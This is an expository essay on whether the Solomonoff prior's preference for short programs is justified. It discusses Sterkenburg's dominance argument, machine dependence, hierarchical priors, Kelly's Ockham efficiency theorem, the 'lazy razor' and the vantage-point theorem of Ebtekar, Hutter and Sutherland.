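The common intuition that a short program is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck also rests on counting. There are at most 1,024 programs of 10 bits. The chance that a given program matches 30 random bits is $2^{-30}$, so the chance that any of the 1,024 does is at most $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. If one of them matches 30 bits of data, coincidence is a poor explanation. Kelly discusses a family of machine learning results that rest on similar reasoning, and he points out that they depend on the *number*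 of candidates, not their length. A list of 1,024 programs of a million bits each, fixed before the data came in, would be just as unlikely to contain a lucky match.

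## The view that any universal weighting will do

The arguments so far do not justify odds of 16 to 1 for program A over program B. Sterkenburg (2016) argues in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that the Solomonoff prior does not need such a justification. Everything we can prove about its success follows from dominance, which a mixture has whenever each of its hypotheses has positive weight. On this view, preferring short programs adds nothing to the guarantee, and A and B could swap weights without damaging the theory.

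### A guarantee for every positive weight

As the account of log loss showed, dominance limits a mixture's regret relative to hypothesis $i$ to $-\log_2 w_i$ bits, where $w_i$ is the weight of that hypothesis. Length appears nowhere in the derivation. It enters only if someone decides to set the weights by length, and other decisions give other bounds:

| How A and B get their weights | Most extra loss relative to A | Most extra loss relative to B |
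|---|---|---|
| By length | 10 bits | 14 bits |
| By length, then swapped | 14 bits | 10 bits |
| Same total, split equally | 10.9 bits | 10.9 bits |
| A by length, B almost ignored ($2^{-1000}$) | 10 bits | 1,000 bits |

Every bound in the table holds for data of any length. Over a million predictions, 14 bits of extra loss average 0.000014 bits per prediction, and even 1,000 bits average 0.001 bits per prediction.

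The bound holds even if A and B are both false, so in his 2026 chapter Sterkenburg treats the hypotheses as a pool of forecasters whose forecasts the mixture averages. He warns that a more attractive guarantee fails, because on some sequences a member of the pool converges on the right predictions but the mixture does not.

### Choosing a machine is choosing weights

Choosing a machine for the Solomonoff prior amounts to choosing weights, and both choices yield the same set of priors. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved this in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* by converting each choice into the other, for any weights that a program can approximate from below. Their result counts against a possible defence of the Solomonoff prior, that its weights are less arbitrary than this table suggests because they come from a machine and a fair coin.

 

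To get from a machine to weights, sort its programs by how they begin. Each program that prints anything starts with a codeword $c_i$, which names some machine $T_i$, and continues with input for $T_i$. Adding up the programs codeword by codeword gives

$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(c_i)}\,P_{T_i}(x),$$

which is a mixture in which the length of the codeword fixes the weight of each hypothesis.

We can build a reference machine from the weights by giving each hypothesis's machine codewords that add up to its weight, where a codeword of n bits counts for 2^-n. A hypothesis with weight 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8, for example, can have the codewords 00 and 010. Some weights may need infinitely many codewords, but there are always enough, because the weights sum to at most 1. The new reference machine reads a codeword and then simulates the machine it stands for. It is universal because every hypothesis has a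 positive weight and therefore a codeword. If the weighting gives the most weight to an extremely complicated hypothesis, the new machine has a short codeword for it.

The input bits need not come from a fair coin either, as the earlier example of a biased coin suggested. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, proved that almost any computable source of input bits yields the same class of priors, as long as no single infinite tape has a positive probability. His construction collects unused input strings for a hypothesis until their combined probability approaches the weight it should get. The earlier coin lands 0 nine times in ten, so an input string's length no longer determines its weight. Tapes that begin with seven 0s have a combined probability of 0.478. To give a hypothesis a weight of 1/2, the machine can assign it those tapes and then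 add smaller and smaller batches to close the gap.

Every universal prior has a fair-coin description, so each favours short codes on some machine. But this holds equally for a prior that favours A and one that favours B, so it gives no reason to choose between them.

A prior can be dominant without coming from a universal machine with random input. Wood and colleagues take a dominant prior, halve its probabilities for all strings of two or more bits, and set the probability of each possible first bit to exactly 1/2. The result still dominates every hypothesis in the class. But no universal machine produces it, because on some input tapes a universal machine imitates machines that never print anything, so its probabilities for a first 0 and a first 1 sum to less than 1. Wood and colleagues leave open whether priors from universal machines have any advantage for induction.

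### The argument from reliability to Occam's razor

Sterkenburg's 2016 paper uses the equivalence against an argument he finds in many writings on the subject, including the standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. The argument is that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth, because Solomonoff predictors favour the continuation that makes the data more compressible and are also reliable, in that their predictions converge on the true probabilities "in essentially every case".

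The phrase "in essentially every case" hides the convergence theorem's assumption that the source of the data is *effective*, Sterkenburg's term for lower semicomputable. By the equivalence just described, Solomonoff predictors are the mixtures that use effective weights and give positive weight to every effective source and to nothing else. The argument then says that predictors that assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. Sterkenburg concludes that it gives us back only what we assumed.

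The same form of argument can be made for any countable class of hypotheses. A forecaster might consider only repeating sequences and give the most weight to those that repeat every million bits or so. Her predictions would converge whenever the sequence does repeat, even if it repeats every two bits. This convergence does not show that a preference for long periods leads to the truth.

Sterkenburg compares the result with a theorem that Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probabilist, published in the 1930s. De Finetti showed that if someone's probability for a sequence depends only on how many 0s and 1s it contains, they predict exactly like someone who believes the sequence comes from a coin of fixed but unknown bias. The theorem reveals the assumption behind a style of prediction, and Sterkenburg reads the equivalence for Solomonoff predictors in the same way, as revealing that they assume effectiveness.

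He sees little reason to accept it as a claim about the world, because computability concerns what we can calculate, and nature need not be limited to that. It is more plausible as a claim about us, since any prediction method we could design must be one we can carry out. A mixture over all such methods would then do nearly as well as the best of them. By 2026 he had concluded that this approach fails too, because a version of Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument shows that the mixture's own predictions fall outside the class of methods it combines.

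The argument succeeds against its target, but it is not evidence against the claim that short programs are more likely to be true, and it does not undermine any independent grounds for thinking that the world favours them. Convergence is also a weak standard for calling two weightings equally good, as the choice of machine shows.

### What a change of machine can do

The invariance theorem limits how much a change of machine can alter a string's complexity, and a similar limit applies to the prior. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

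$$2^{-c}M_V(x)\leq M_U(x)\leq 2^{c}M_V(x).$$

According to *Law without law* (2017), researchers in algorithmic information theory use such inequalities to justify picking an arbitrary universal machine and defining everything relative to it.

A small constant is enough to reverse the odds between A and B. Suppose that $U$ prints nothing when its tape begins with 111111, and let $V$ be a copy of $U$ that runs B instead. On $V$, program A still takes 10 bits but B takes only 6, so the odds are now 16 to 1 in favor of B. (B's old 14-bit version still works, but adds less than half a percent to its weight.) If only A and B fit the data, a learner using $U$ assigns 94% probability to the next bit being 1, while a learner using $V$ assigns 94% to it being 0. Every program for $V$ has an equivalent for $U$ that is at most 8 bits longer, so the constant is 8 bits, far less than the length of a realistic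 interpreter.

The constant can also be enormous. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary universal computer and a string $s$ of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ on that computer. He defines a second computer that prints $s$ when its input is 0 and, when its input starts with 1, runs the rest on the ordinary computer. The second computer is also universal and makes every ordinary program only one bit longer, yet it gives $s$ a probability of at least 1/2.

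The same trick can change the prediction of the next bit. Let $x$ be a 1,000-bit record with probability $2^{-1000}$ on an ordinary machine. A modified machine reserves the one-bit code 0 for a program that prints $x$ followed by a 1. After seeing $x$, it assigns a probability of at most $2^{-1000}$ to the next bit being 0. Another machine could assign an equally low probability to the next bit being 1.

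If a 0 comes next, the modified machine loses at least 1,000 bits on that single prediction. Its *total* loss is still only one bit more than the ordinary machine's, because it predicted the first 1,000 bits almost perfectly. The regret bound holds, but it doesn't prevent a large loss on the prediction someone is about to act on.

The difference in complexity per bit between two machines shrinks to zero as strings get longer, provided we choose the machines first. Sterkenburg points out that if we choose the machines after the string, they can differ on it by any amount.

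Even with both machines fixed, their predictions need not converge as data accumulate. Suppose one learner gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 while another gives it 1/4, and they swap these probabilities at every step. Their total losses never differ by more than one bit, although they disagree forever. Sterkenburg wrote in 2016 that any two Solomonoff predictors converge on the same probabilities, but in a 2026 chapter he reports that for every pair there are sequences on which they do not. If the source is computable, both predictors converge on the true probabilities with probability 1, so their predictions also converge with each other. Computable approximations don't have even this guarantee, which is one half of a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth poses for defenders of Solomonoff prediction.

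### Replies to machine dependence

According to Sterkenburg, Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on the choice of machine as a serious flaw and searched for an objective machine, but in his later writings he accepted it and treated the choice as a way to express prior information. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had made a similar change. He first proposed a single measure of how strongly evidence confirms a prediction, and later a continuum of measures from which the user must choose.

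This is a sensible policy for someone who has relevant knowledge. A person who knows that a program in a particular language generated the data has a good reason to measure length in that language. Someone who knows nothing of the kind has no more reason to choose $U$ than $V$. The choice also has to come before the data, because afterwards one can always find a machine that makes the data look simple. (An alternative is to keep the machine fixed and let programs look up what the learner already knows.)

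Müller tried to find weights for the machines themselves, based on the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate. The computer with the built-in string $s$ can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, while the ordinary one needs all million bits of $s$ to imitate it. Müller turned this idea into a random walk. Reading one bit turns a computer into the one that handles the rest of the input. At each step the walk moves to one of the two possible successors, chosen by a fair coin if both are universal. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each computer, those shares would be natural weights, and using them to average over all computers would give a prior that depends on no particular machine.

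Müller shows that no such shares exist by constructing an endless series of universal computers, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1 along the series. If the probabilities were 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, a walk that entered at the first computer would have a 29% chance of never leaving the series. He compares the series to a computer virus, because each member mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

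Some restricted sets of computers have stable shares, but we must still choose which set to use. Suppose that every computer in a set passes its output through a rule that swaps $s$ with a string of a million 0s. In the new set $s$ is simple and the million 0s are complex, but the computers imitate each other exactly as before, so we can't tell from their relations which set is the natural one. This resembles Kelly's example of the instruments that report green and grue. Müller argues that any attempt to remove machine dependence will meet the same ambiguity. His proof covers the random walk, and he supports the wider conclusion with a persuasive analogy.

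Another option is to be uncertain about the machine. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, puts a *hyperprior* $\mathcal H$ over universal machines and averages their priors:

$$P_{\mathcal H}(x)=\sum_i \mathcal H(U_i)\,M_{U_i}(x).$$

Young proves that every such average equals the Solomonoff prior of some single universal machine, and that every Solomonoff prior equals some such average, so averaging produces no new priors. It replaces an arbitrary choice of machine with an arbitrary choice of hyperprior. For example, giving $U$ and $V$ equal weight favours B over A by about 8 to 1, because $V$ gives B far more weight than $U$ gives to either program. To make A and B equally likely, $V$ would need a weight of about 6%.

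Averaging does help a learner who sees many separate sequences from one source. An ordinary Solomonoff predictor starts from scratch on each sequence, so if it can lose up to 14 extra bits on each one, it can lose up to 1,400 on 100 sequences. A hierarchical predictor carries over what it has learned about the machines. If its hyperprior gives the source a weight of $2^{-14}$, it loses at most 14 extra bits across all 100. But that bound still depends on the hyperprior, as Young acknowledges, and a poor choice can make it arbitrarily large.

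One can also refuse to draw conclusions that depend on the machine. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, debate a theory in which algorithmic probability gives the objective chance of what an observer will experience next. The theory counts a statement as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine, with the machine held fixed as the data grow. To show that such statements can have content, they contrast universal priors with two nearly identical coins, one fair and one that lands heads 51% of the time. The coins' probabilities for 1,000 heads in a row differ by a factor of about 400 million, and the factor keeps growing with more heads. For two universal priors, the factor never exceeds a fixed constant. One prediction that holds on every machine is that a long enough run of 1s makes another 1 almost certain.

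McQueen and Müller concede that "long enough" has no exact definition, and compare this to physicists' approximations that hold when some quantity is "small". The policy yields no answer for A and B, since $U$ and $V$ give opposite odds. It keeps the results everyone accepts by not ranking hypotheses that the data have not yet separated.

### Whether the size of the bound favours short programs

The best argument for weighting by program length is that, even if only dominance matters, weightings differ in how strongly they dominate. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the property with an explicit constant, $M(x)\geq 2^{-K(\rho)}\rho(x)$, so the regret relative to a hypothesis $\rho$ is at most $K(\rho)$ bits. Other weightings can do far worse. If we number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give hypothesis $i$ a weight of $2^{-i}$, the weighting is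 universal, but its bound for hypothesis 1,000,000 is a million bits. With weights of $1/(i(i+1))$, the bound is 40 bits. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) notes that $K$ lies between $\log_2 i$ and $\log_2 i+2\log_2\log_2 i$ for most hypotheses, which is between 20 and 29 bits for a typical hypothesis near number 1,000,000.

Weighting by length is in fact close to the best possible for all hypotheses at once. Suppose that someone proposes a computable weighting $v$ that takes $d$ bits to describe. The coding argument that Schmidhuber applied to histories works for hypotheses as well, and gives

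$$K(\rho)\ \leq\ d+c-\log_2 v(\rho).$$

So the bound from length exceeds the bound from $v$ by at most $d+c$ bits, whichever hypothesis predicts best. This is an advantage over a weighting like $2^{-i}$, and it shows that the claim that any universal weighting will do is too strong if one cares about losses in finite time.

The bounds stay small because the weights fall slowly along the list. The weights could fall just as slowly along a list in a different order, so this is not an advantage for simplicity as such. Lengths measured on $V$ are near-optimal in the same sense as lengths measured on $U$, and a margin of $d+c$ bits is too coarse to resolve a difference of four bits.

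For A and B, the better weighting depends on how often each kind of program is right. If A is right 16 times in 17, weighting by length gives an average bound of about 10.2 bits, compared with 10.9 for the equal split. If each is right half the time, weighting by length gives 12 bits, and the equal split still gives 10.9. Weighting by length gives the lower average only if A is right more than about 77% of the time. To defend the 16 to 1 ratio by the size of the bound, one therefore needs to know how often the shorter program is right, which can't be inferred from dominance.

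## The view that simplicity helps inquiry without being a sign of truth

Nobody knows how often the 10-bit program A is right when it disagrees with the 14-bit program B. Some defenders of simplicity say this doesn't matter, because trying simple hypotheses first is a good policy even if the truth may well be complex. Kelly argues that the policy spares the inquirer changes of mind, and zulupineapple argues that it saves working time. A paper from September 2026 argues that it limits how far any realistic rival can get ahead.

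### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly rejects the usual defences of Occam's razor but offers his own. He imagines an experiment that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals. The task is to work out the total without knowing when the last particle will come. If two have appeared so far, Kelly advises answering "two" and changing to "three" only if a third appears.

Someone who jumps ahead and answers "three" must eventually go back to "two" if no more particles appear, because otherwise she would never reach the truth. If the third particle then appears, she has to return to "three".

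| Particles in the end | Most changes of mind, starting from "two" | Most changes of mind, starting from "three" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

Someone who jumps ahead makes one extra reversal in the worst case, whatever the total is. But if the third particle appears at once, she never changes her mind, while the person who said "two" has to.

Kelly had compared a fixed preference for simplicity to a broken thermometer, so he needs to explain how fixed advice could help anyone find the truth. He gives the example of a lost driver who asks a local resident for the way home. The resident directs every driver to the same motorway entrance without knowing where any of them lives. A driver who ignores her may have to turn back before the real journey starts.

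Many scientific effects behave like the particles. For example, a very flat parabola looks like a straight line until the measurements are precise enough. In Kelly's example with noisy data, the task is to find which of two averages differ from zero, when their true values are 0.05 and 0.005. A standard statistical rule, the Bayesian information criterion, starts to favour "both are zero" at around 200 observations. It switches to "one is nonzero" at around 30,000, and to "both are nonzero" when the sample size is in the millions. After an unstable start, the rule adds complexity one step at a time and never reverses a step.

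### The efficiency theorem

*Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods* (Mayo-Wilson and Kelly, 2010) generalises the particle example. An *effect* is something that may take arbitrarily long to appear but stays on record once it does. The set of all effects that will ever appear determines which theory is true. A theory's complexity is the number of steps in the longest chain of theories leading up to it. At each step, the data can look as though the earlier theory is true for any length of time before a new effect refutes it. Once two particles have appeared, the theory that there are exactly two has complexity 0, the theory that there are three has complexity 1, and the theory that there are five has complexity 3.

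A method follows Occam's razor if it always either names the one simplest theory that fits the data or suspends judgement. It is *stalwart* if it never drops a theory that is still the simplest. Let $\rho(M,w)$ be the number of times that method $M$ retracts an answer if $w$ is the true course of events, and let $C(n)$ contain all the possible courses of events with complexity $n$. A method $M$ is *efficient* if, for every rival $M'$ that also converges on the truth and has given the same answers so far,

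$$\sup_{w\in C(n)}\rho(M,w)\ \leq\ \sup_{w\in C(n)}\rho(M',w)\quad\text{for every }n.$$

Mayo-Wilson and Kelly prove that, among methods that converge on the truth and never give an answer the data have refuted, the efficient ones are exactly those that are always stalwart and follow Occam's razor. Every other method is at some point worse than a rival at every level of complexity.

In the proof, the third particle is delayed until the method answers "two", which it must eventually do, or it would fail if the total were two. The third particle then appears, the fourth is delayed until the method answers "three", and so on. Any convergent method can be made to give every answer in the series this way, so none can beat a method that goes through the series once. A method that starts with too high an answer has to change its answer an extra time to return to the start of the series.

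The comparison is separate for each $n$ because every method's overall worst case is infinite when there is no limit on the number of particles. Computer scientists similarly compare running times on inputs of the same length. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly also find that tossing coins does not help here, although it does in rock-paper-scissors, where a random player is harder to exploit.

The theorem relies on restrictive assumptions: the number of effects is finite, each theory corresponds to exactly one set of effects, and all maximal chains of theories have the same length. The result also depends more on retractions than on errors. At every complexity above zero, the data can make any convergent method commit arbitrarily many errors, so counting errors favours the razor only when the simplest theory is true.

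### What the theorem can and cannot support

*Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* (Fitzpatrick, 2013) illustrates the argument with emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or those first observed before some time $t$ are green and the rest are blue. Someone who starts with "all green" changes their mind at most once. Someone who starts with "blue from 2050" may have to change their mind twice, first if emeralds found after 2050 are still green and again if blue ones appear later.

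Every universal prior faces the problem of a program that copies the current best one for a million bits and then prints the opposite. Kelly's argument gives a reason to prefer the original program. That reason still holds if we use words like "grue" and "bleen", because complexity depends on which possibilities the data can distinguish, and relabelling the colours does not change that.

Which hypothesis is simplest depends on which possibilities are on the list. Suppose the candidates are "blue from 2050" and every sequence that departs from it once and never returns. "All green" is still on the list, as the sequence that departs in 2050, but "blue from 2050" is now the simplest hypothesis. A person who starts with "all green" may have to move to "blue from 2050" when the first blue emerald appears, and then move again if the sequence departs from that later. Kelly treats the list as part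 of the problem given to the inquirer. That is reasonable for a scientist with background knowledge, but a universal prior is meant for a learner without any.

For programs in general, the argument gives no reason to prefer short ones. Suppose we are asking whether A or B produced the data. The next bit will settle this, so the data cannot keep fitting one answer indefinitely while the other remains possible. By Kelly's 2005 definition, neither program is uniquely simplest, and the inquirer should wait for the next bit. *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness* uses a more permissive definition, which lets a method conjecture any answer that the data would eventually refute if it were false. It proves that a method must follow Occam's razor in this sense if it is to reach the truth without returning to an answer it has abandoned. But A and B both qualify, so neither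 definition gives a reason to prefer A for being four bits shorter.

Kelly accepts this limit and considers the razor a bad idea for inferring arbitrary computable functions. In *Ockham, Complexity, and Truth*, he objects that algorithmic information theorists have not explained why a bias towards their kind of simplicity should help the search for truth more than other biases.

Fitzpatrick's main criticism applies even where the theorem holds. People who board an aircraft are betting their lives on scientific theories, so they need grounds for confidence in what those theories predict about this flight. Learning that a theory was chosen by a policy with few reversals does not give them those grounds. Kelly replies that a scientist who never commits to a theory will either fail to reach the truth or take longer to settle on it, so efficient inquiry requires belief. This may be a good reason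 to adopt a belief, but it does not determine how much to stake on it. In the example of the two levers, AIXI needs the odds of A against B, which a rule for choosing which theory to announce does not provide.

Worst cases can also be a poor guide when some probabilities are known. Suppose a third particle has a 90% chance of arriving in the next hour and no others will come. Answering "two" leads to 0.9 changes of mind on average, while answering "three" and waiting out the hour leads to 0.1. Fitzpatrick notes that Kelly makes no claim about such averages.

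The argument has two further limits. Fitzpatrick doubts that scientists often have methods guaranteed to reach the truth. The argument also cannot be used to rank two programs that print the same infinite sequence through different computations, because no method can be guaranteed to choose correctly between theories that agree on all possible data.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi is more sympathetic in *Occam's Razor* (2016). He thinks experience flatly contradicts the idea that simpler theories are more likely to be true, and he finds Kelly's account of simplicity as a guide to inquiry much more promising. He is not fully convinced by the theorems' definitions of "complexity" and "faster", but he expects Kelly and his collaborators can fix them.

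### The cheapest model first

In *Against Occam's Razor*, zulupineapple proposes a "lazy razor", which is to choose whichever competing model is easiest to work with, meaning the one that takes the least working time or money. He or she argues that people can try many easy models quickly, so they find a good one sooner.

The lazy razor and the length ordering often give the same ranking. Both rank a model with two parameters above a random one with a billion, and both usually rank a Turing machine with six states above one with seven. According to zulupineapple, this overlap is the main reason Occam's razor seems to work so well. People who prefer the shorter model save effort without calculating how much, and then attribute their success to the simplicity of nature.

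Ranking theories by simplicity and ranking them by ease of use can give different results when useful tools already exist. If mathematicians have developed powerful methods for one theory and none for its rival, the first may be easier to use even if it takes longer to state. Human brains are another of zulupineapple's examples. They are extremely complicated, but evolution has already produced them, so a model that relies on human judgement can be easy to use.

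Running time can also reverse the ordering. Suppose someone writes a program at one minute per bit, then carries out its steps by hand at one step per second. A takes 10 minutes to write and 68 minutes to run. B takes 14 minutes to write and 16 seconds to run, so B is much easier. On an ordinary computer both run in an instant, and A is easier because it is shorter. zulupineapple makes the same point about simulating Turing machines by hand, and adds that with cheap computers the time needed to build a machine matters more.

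A commenter on the post objects that this confuses how probable a model is with which model to use. Engineers use Newton's theory of gravity because it is convenient and accurate enough, without believing it is exactly true. zulupineapple largely concedes the point and says that the lazy prior mostly encodes usefulness.

The distinction also affects the order in which to test the models. Suppose exactly one of A and B is right, and the inquirer works by hand and stops on finding the right one. If they are equally likely, testing B first takes about 53 minutes on average, and testing A first takes about 85. But if A is more than about 5.5 times as likely as B, testing A first is quicker on average, even though A takes longer to test. At the Solomonoff prior's odds of 16 to 1, the inquirer should start with A. Starting with the model that is quicker to test is best only when the probabilities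 do not differ too much, so the lazy razor cannot replace a judgement about what is likely.

Ease also depends on who is reasoning. Another objection in the comments is that people find it natural to reason about witches, so the lazy razor might lead them to explain things by witchcraft. Program length depends less on the reasoner, at least once everyone has agreed on a machine. zulupineapple suggests settling such disputes by experiment, giving two forecasters with different priors the same problem and the same amount of time to see who finds the more accurate model. That would test how well a prior works as a tool for a particular job, and the lazy razor is meant only as such a tool.

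### No free lunch

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) begin by showing why a learner needs a preference among hypotheses before seeing any data. Their example is an unknown function $f$ that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. The learner has seen that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, and has to predict $f(0)$.

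The other 16 values could be anything, so $19^{16}$ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. Exactly $19^{15}$ of these functions produce any given value of $f(0)$. A learner who treats all functions as equally likely therefore gives each value a probability of 1/19, the same as before seeing any data. This is a *no-free-lunch* result. Averaged over all possible functions, no method of prediction beats chance on cases it has not seen.

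Most people would guess that $f(x)=x$, and hence that $f(0)=0$. But the following cubic fits just as well, with arithmetic modulo 19 (keeping only the remainder after division by 19):

$$f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\equiv x^3-4x^2-6x+9 \pmod{19}.$$

The product is zero at each of the three observed points, so the cubic agrees with $f(x)=x$ there. At 0 it gives 9.

Guesses like $f(x)=x$ have worked in the past, but Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learning from past problems is itself a learning problem, to which the same counting applies. There are four functions from one bit to one bit: copy the bit, flip it, always return 0, and always return 1. Suppose a learner has faced two problems, and "copy" was the answer to both. The third answer could still be any of the four functions, so there are four possible histories, one for each. If all histories are equally likely, the earlier successes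 of "copy" are no evidence about the next problem. The same argument applies to functions with $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, if we treat each of the $k^n$ functions as a single value to predict.

The argument also applies to evolution. Suppose each creature in an infinite population computes some function from 0–18 to 0–18, and survives a day only if it gives the right output for that day's input. If the initial population contains all functions in equal numbers, the creatures that survive the first three days will do no better than chance when they get a new input on the fourth.

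Learning is still possible given these results, but it requires a preference that cannot come from the data. Anyone who appeals to the past success of simplicity must therefore already assume some preference.

### Few hypotheses or short ones

Learning theory proves that a rule chosen from a small set probably does about as well on new cases as it did on old ones, but it does not determine which small set to use. There are $19^2=361$ straight lines modulo 19, including $f(x)=x$. There are also 361 functions of the form $x^3-4x^2+ax+b$, including the cubic $f_2$. Because the two sets are the same size, limiting the search to either one gives equal protection against a lucky fit. The second set looks contrived, but that is a judgement made by the person looking, and the proof does not use it.

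As Kelly pointed out, the theorems that seem to favour short programs also depend on the number of candidates rather than their length. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), Shalizi shows this by numbering all classification rules and keeping only those whose number is $m^{m^m}$ for some prime $m$ no larger than the number of data points, $n$. Most of these rules are very long, but there are only about $n/\ln n$ of them.

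With 100 data points there are 25 such rules, one for each prime up to 100. A rule that is wrong 10% of the time has a chance of $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, of getting all 100 right, so the chance that any of the 25 does so by luck is at most about 1 in 1,500. The same calculation would apply to 25 very short rules.

One could object that "rule number $97^{97^{97}}$" is a short description, so Shalizi's rules are simple after all. A list of 25 rules of a million bits each, written by coin toss before the data arrive, avoids this objection, because almost certainly none of them has a short description. But someone who has the list can pick out any of the rules with a number from 1 to 25, which takes only five bits.

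### Preferring what is within reach

Ebtekar and colleagues use this kind of distance in place of simplicity. A piece of information is *accessible* to a learner if the learner can find or produce it from a short instruction. The text of *Hamlet* is many thousands of words long, but someone with the right software can fetch it with one line of code, and someone who knows the play needs only its title. A learner's *information vantage point* is everything already available to it.

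The underlying idea comes from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. A forecaster can reasonably aim to do nearly as well as any method it could have used. It cannot hope to match every possible rival, because some rival has next year's sports results written into its code. But nobody could have used that rival, so doing worse than it is not a failing. In the modulo-19 example, a simple program can settle on $f(x)=x$ after the first observation. Picking out the cubic in advance would require writing in information equivalent to all three observations.

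To make this exact, they give the reference machine a second input tape, called an *oracle*, that holds the learner's background information $q$. It might hold a snapshot of the web, for example. The universal prior relative to $q$ is

$$M^q(x)=\text{the probability that a coin-tossed program with access to }q\text{ prints a string beginning with }x.$$

This is the usual coin-tossing experiment, except that a program can now look things up on the tape. If a million-bit program is stored there, the coin tosses only have to produce the bits needed to find it.

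### The vantage-point theorem

Let $p$ be the code of a rival forecaster, including any data built into it, and let $\mu_p(x)$ be the probability that the rival gives to the data $x$. The *information* that $p$ holds about $x$, beyond what is in $q$, is the number of bits that a universal predictor would save by having $p$ on its tape as well:

$$I^q(p:x)=\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}.$$

Theorem 3 of the paper limits how far the rival can get ahead in total log loss $L$:

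$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\ \leq\ I^q(p:x)+c,$$

where the constant $c$ depends only on the reference machine. The bound holds for every data string, even one chosen by an adversary.

The proof is short. A universal machine that has $p$ on its tape can run it, and the instruction to do so has a fixed length. So $M^p(x)$ is at least a fixed fraction of $\mu_p(x)$. Adding $q$ to the tape does little harm, because a short program can ignore it, and so $M^{p,q}(x)$ is at least a fixed fraction of $M^p(x)$. Putting these together, $\mu_p(x)$ is at most a constant times $M^{p,q}(x)$. Dividing by $M^q(x)$ and taking logarithms gives the theorem. (The full version is slightly stronger, because it also subtracts the information in $q$ that the rival lacks.)

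Suppose the data are the results of 100 matches that look like coin tosses to the learner. The learner loses about 100 bits. A rival with the results in its code loses almost nothing, so it leads by about 100 bits, which is how much information about the matches its code contains. If a rival's code instead contains a billion random digits unrelated to the matches, a bound based on code length would allow it a lead of a billion bits, while the new bound allows it almost none. This is the theorem's main improvement on the familiar regret bound.

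A second result applies to attempts to construct such a rival. If a recipe of $r$ bits generates code from $q$ and coin tosses, the code will on average contain at most about $r$ bits of extra information about the data. By the same inequality, the chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits or more is below one in a million.

### Low regret and belief

The theorem guarantees that the learner will not fall far behind, but not that it will predict well. If the data are coin tosses, every forecaster without inside information does badly, including $M^q$. Ebtekar and colleagues say that we cannot be sure $M^q$ will be accurate, only that no realistic alternative is substantially better.

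It is still a good answer to the no-free-lunch results. Averaged over all sequences, $M^q$ does slightly worse than a forecaster that always gives each bit a probability of 1/2. But that forecaster is a very short program, so $M^q$ never trails it by more than a fixed number of bits. On a sequence of a million 0s, the forecaster loses a million bits, while $M^q$ loses at most the length of a program that prints 0s forever. A learner using $M^q$ risks a small, fixed loss for a possible unlimited gain, and does not need to believe that the world has patterns.

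However, as with the ordinary regret bound, a learner would lose at most four bits if the weights of A and B were swapped. The theorem therefore gives a learner good reason to consider all programs and use all its information, but not to prefer A. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that an idealised learner may use $M^q$ to model its own uncertainty. This permits it to treat the weights as degrees of belief, but an agent choosing between two levers would want some reason to think these weights are better than the swapped ones.

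### Whether the arbitrariness returns

Measuring length relative to a vantage point is meant to remove the arbitrary choice of machine. If the learner has access to a better computer or programming language, $q$ contains it, and a short instruction can run it. This does make the choice less arbitrary, because what a learner has available is a fact about its situation that holds before the data arrive.

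But the layout of the tape now matters. The paper gives one way to encode an address, which uses 5 bits for address 4 and 39 bits for address 1,000,000. If a program has no shorter description, moving it from address 1,000,000 to address 4 multiplies its weight by $2^{34}$, or about 17 billion. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly observe that a library of every possible book is useless, because directions to a book are as long as the book itself, unless somebody has put *Hamlet* on an altar. The position of the altar then determines which books have short directions, much as the choice of machine determined which programs had short descriptions.

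They can reply that the layout is part of the vantage point, and that the learner did not choose it. This is a fair reply for an AI program running on a particular computer, because an engineer has already decided what is stored where. For a person, it is less clear what belongs on the tape, which could hold what she remembers, every book she owns, or the whole internet. Each choice gives different weights, and the theorem holds for all of them.

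Accessible information can also be wrong. A learner whose shelves are full of astrology will find astrological hypotheses very accessible and give them a high weight. Its regret will still be low, because data will correct the predictions at a limited cost. But if two such hypotheses fit the data equally well, the one with the shorter reference is not thereby more likely to be true. One might hope that evolution and science have filled our shelves with mostly reliable material. Ebtekar and colleagues cannot appeal to that record as the ultimate justification, because their own argument about learning from past problems rules it out. (They raise the same objection to defences of simplicity that cite the success of neural networks.)

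### Unlimited time

The theorem also sets no limit on computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that with infinite computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They leave versions of accessibility with time limits to future work.

Suppose the tape holds the answers to a long test, encrypted with a 128-bit key. A short program can try every key until the output is readable. At a billion billion keys per second, the search could take several hundred times the age of the universe. Under the theorem's definition the answers are still accessible, and $M^q$ predicts them almost perfectly after a modest initial loss, though no actual forecaster with the same tape could.

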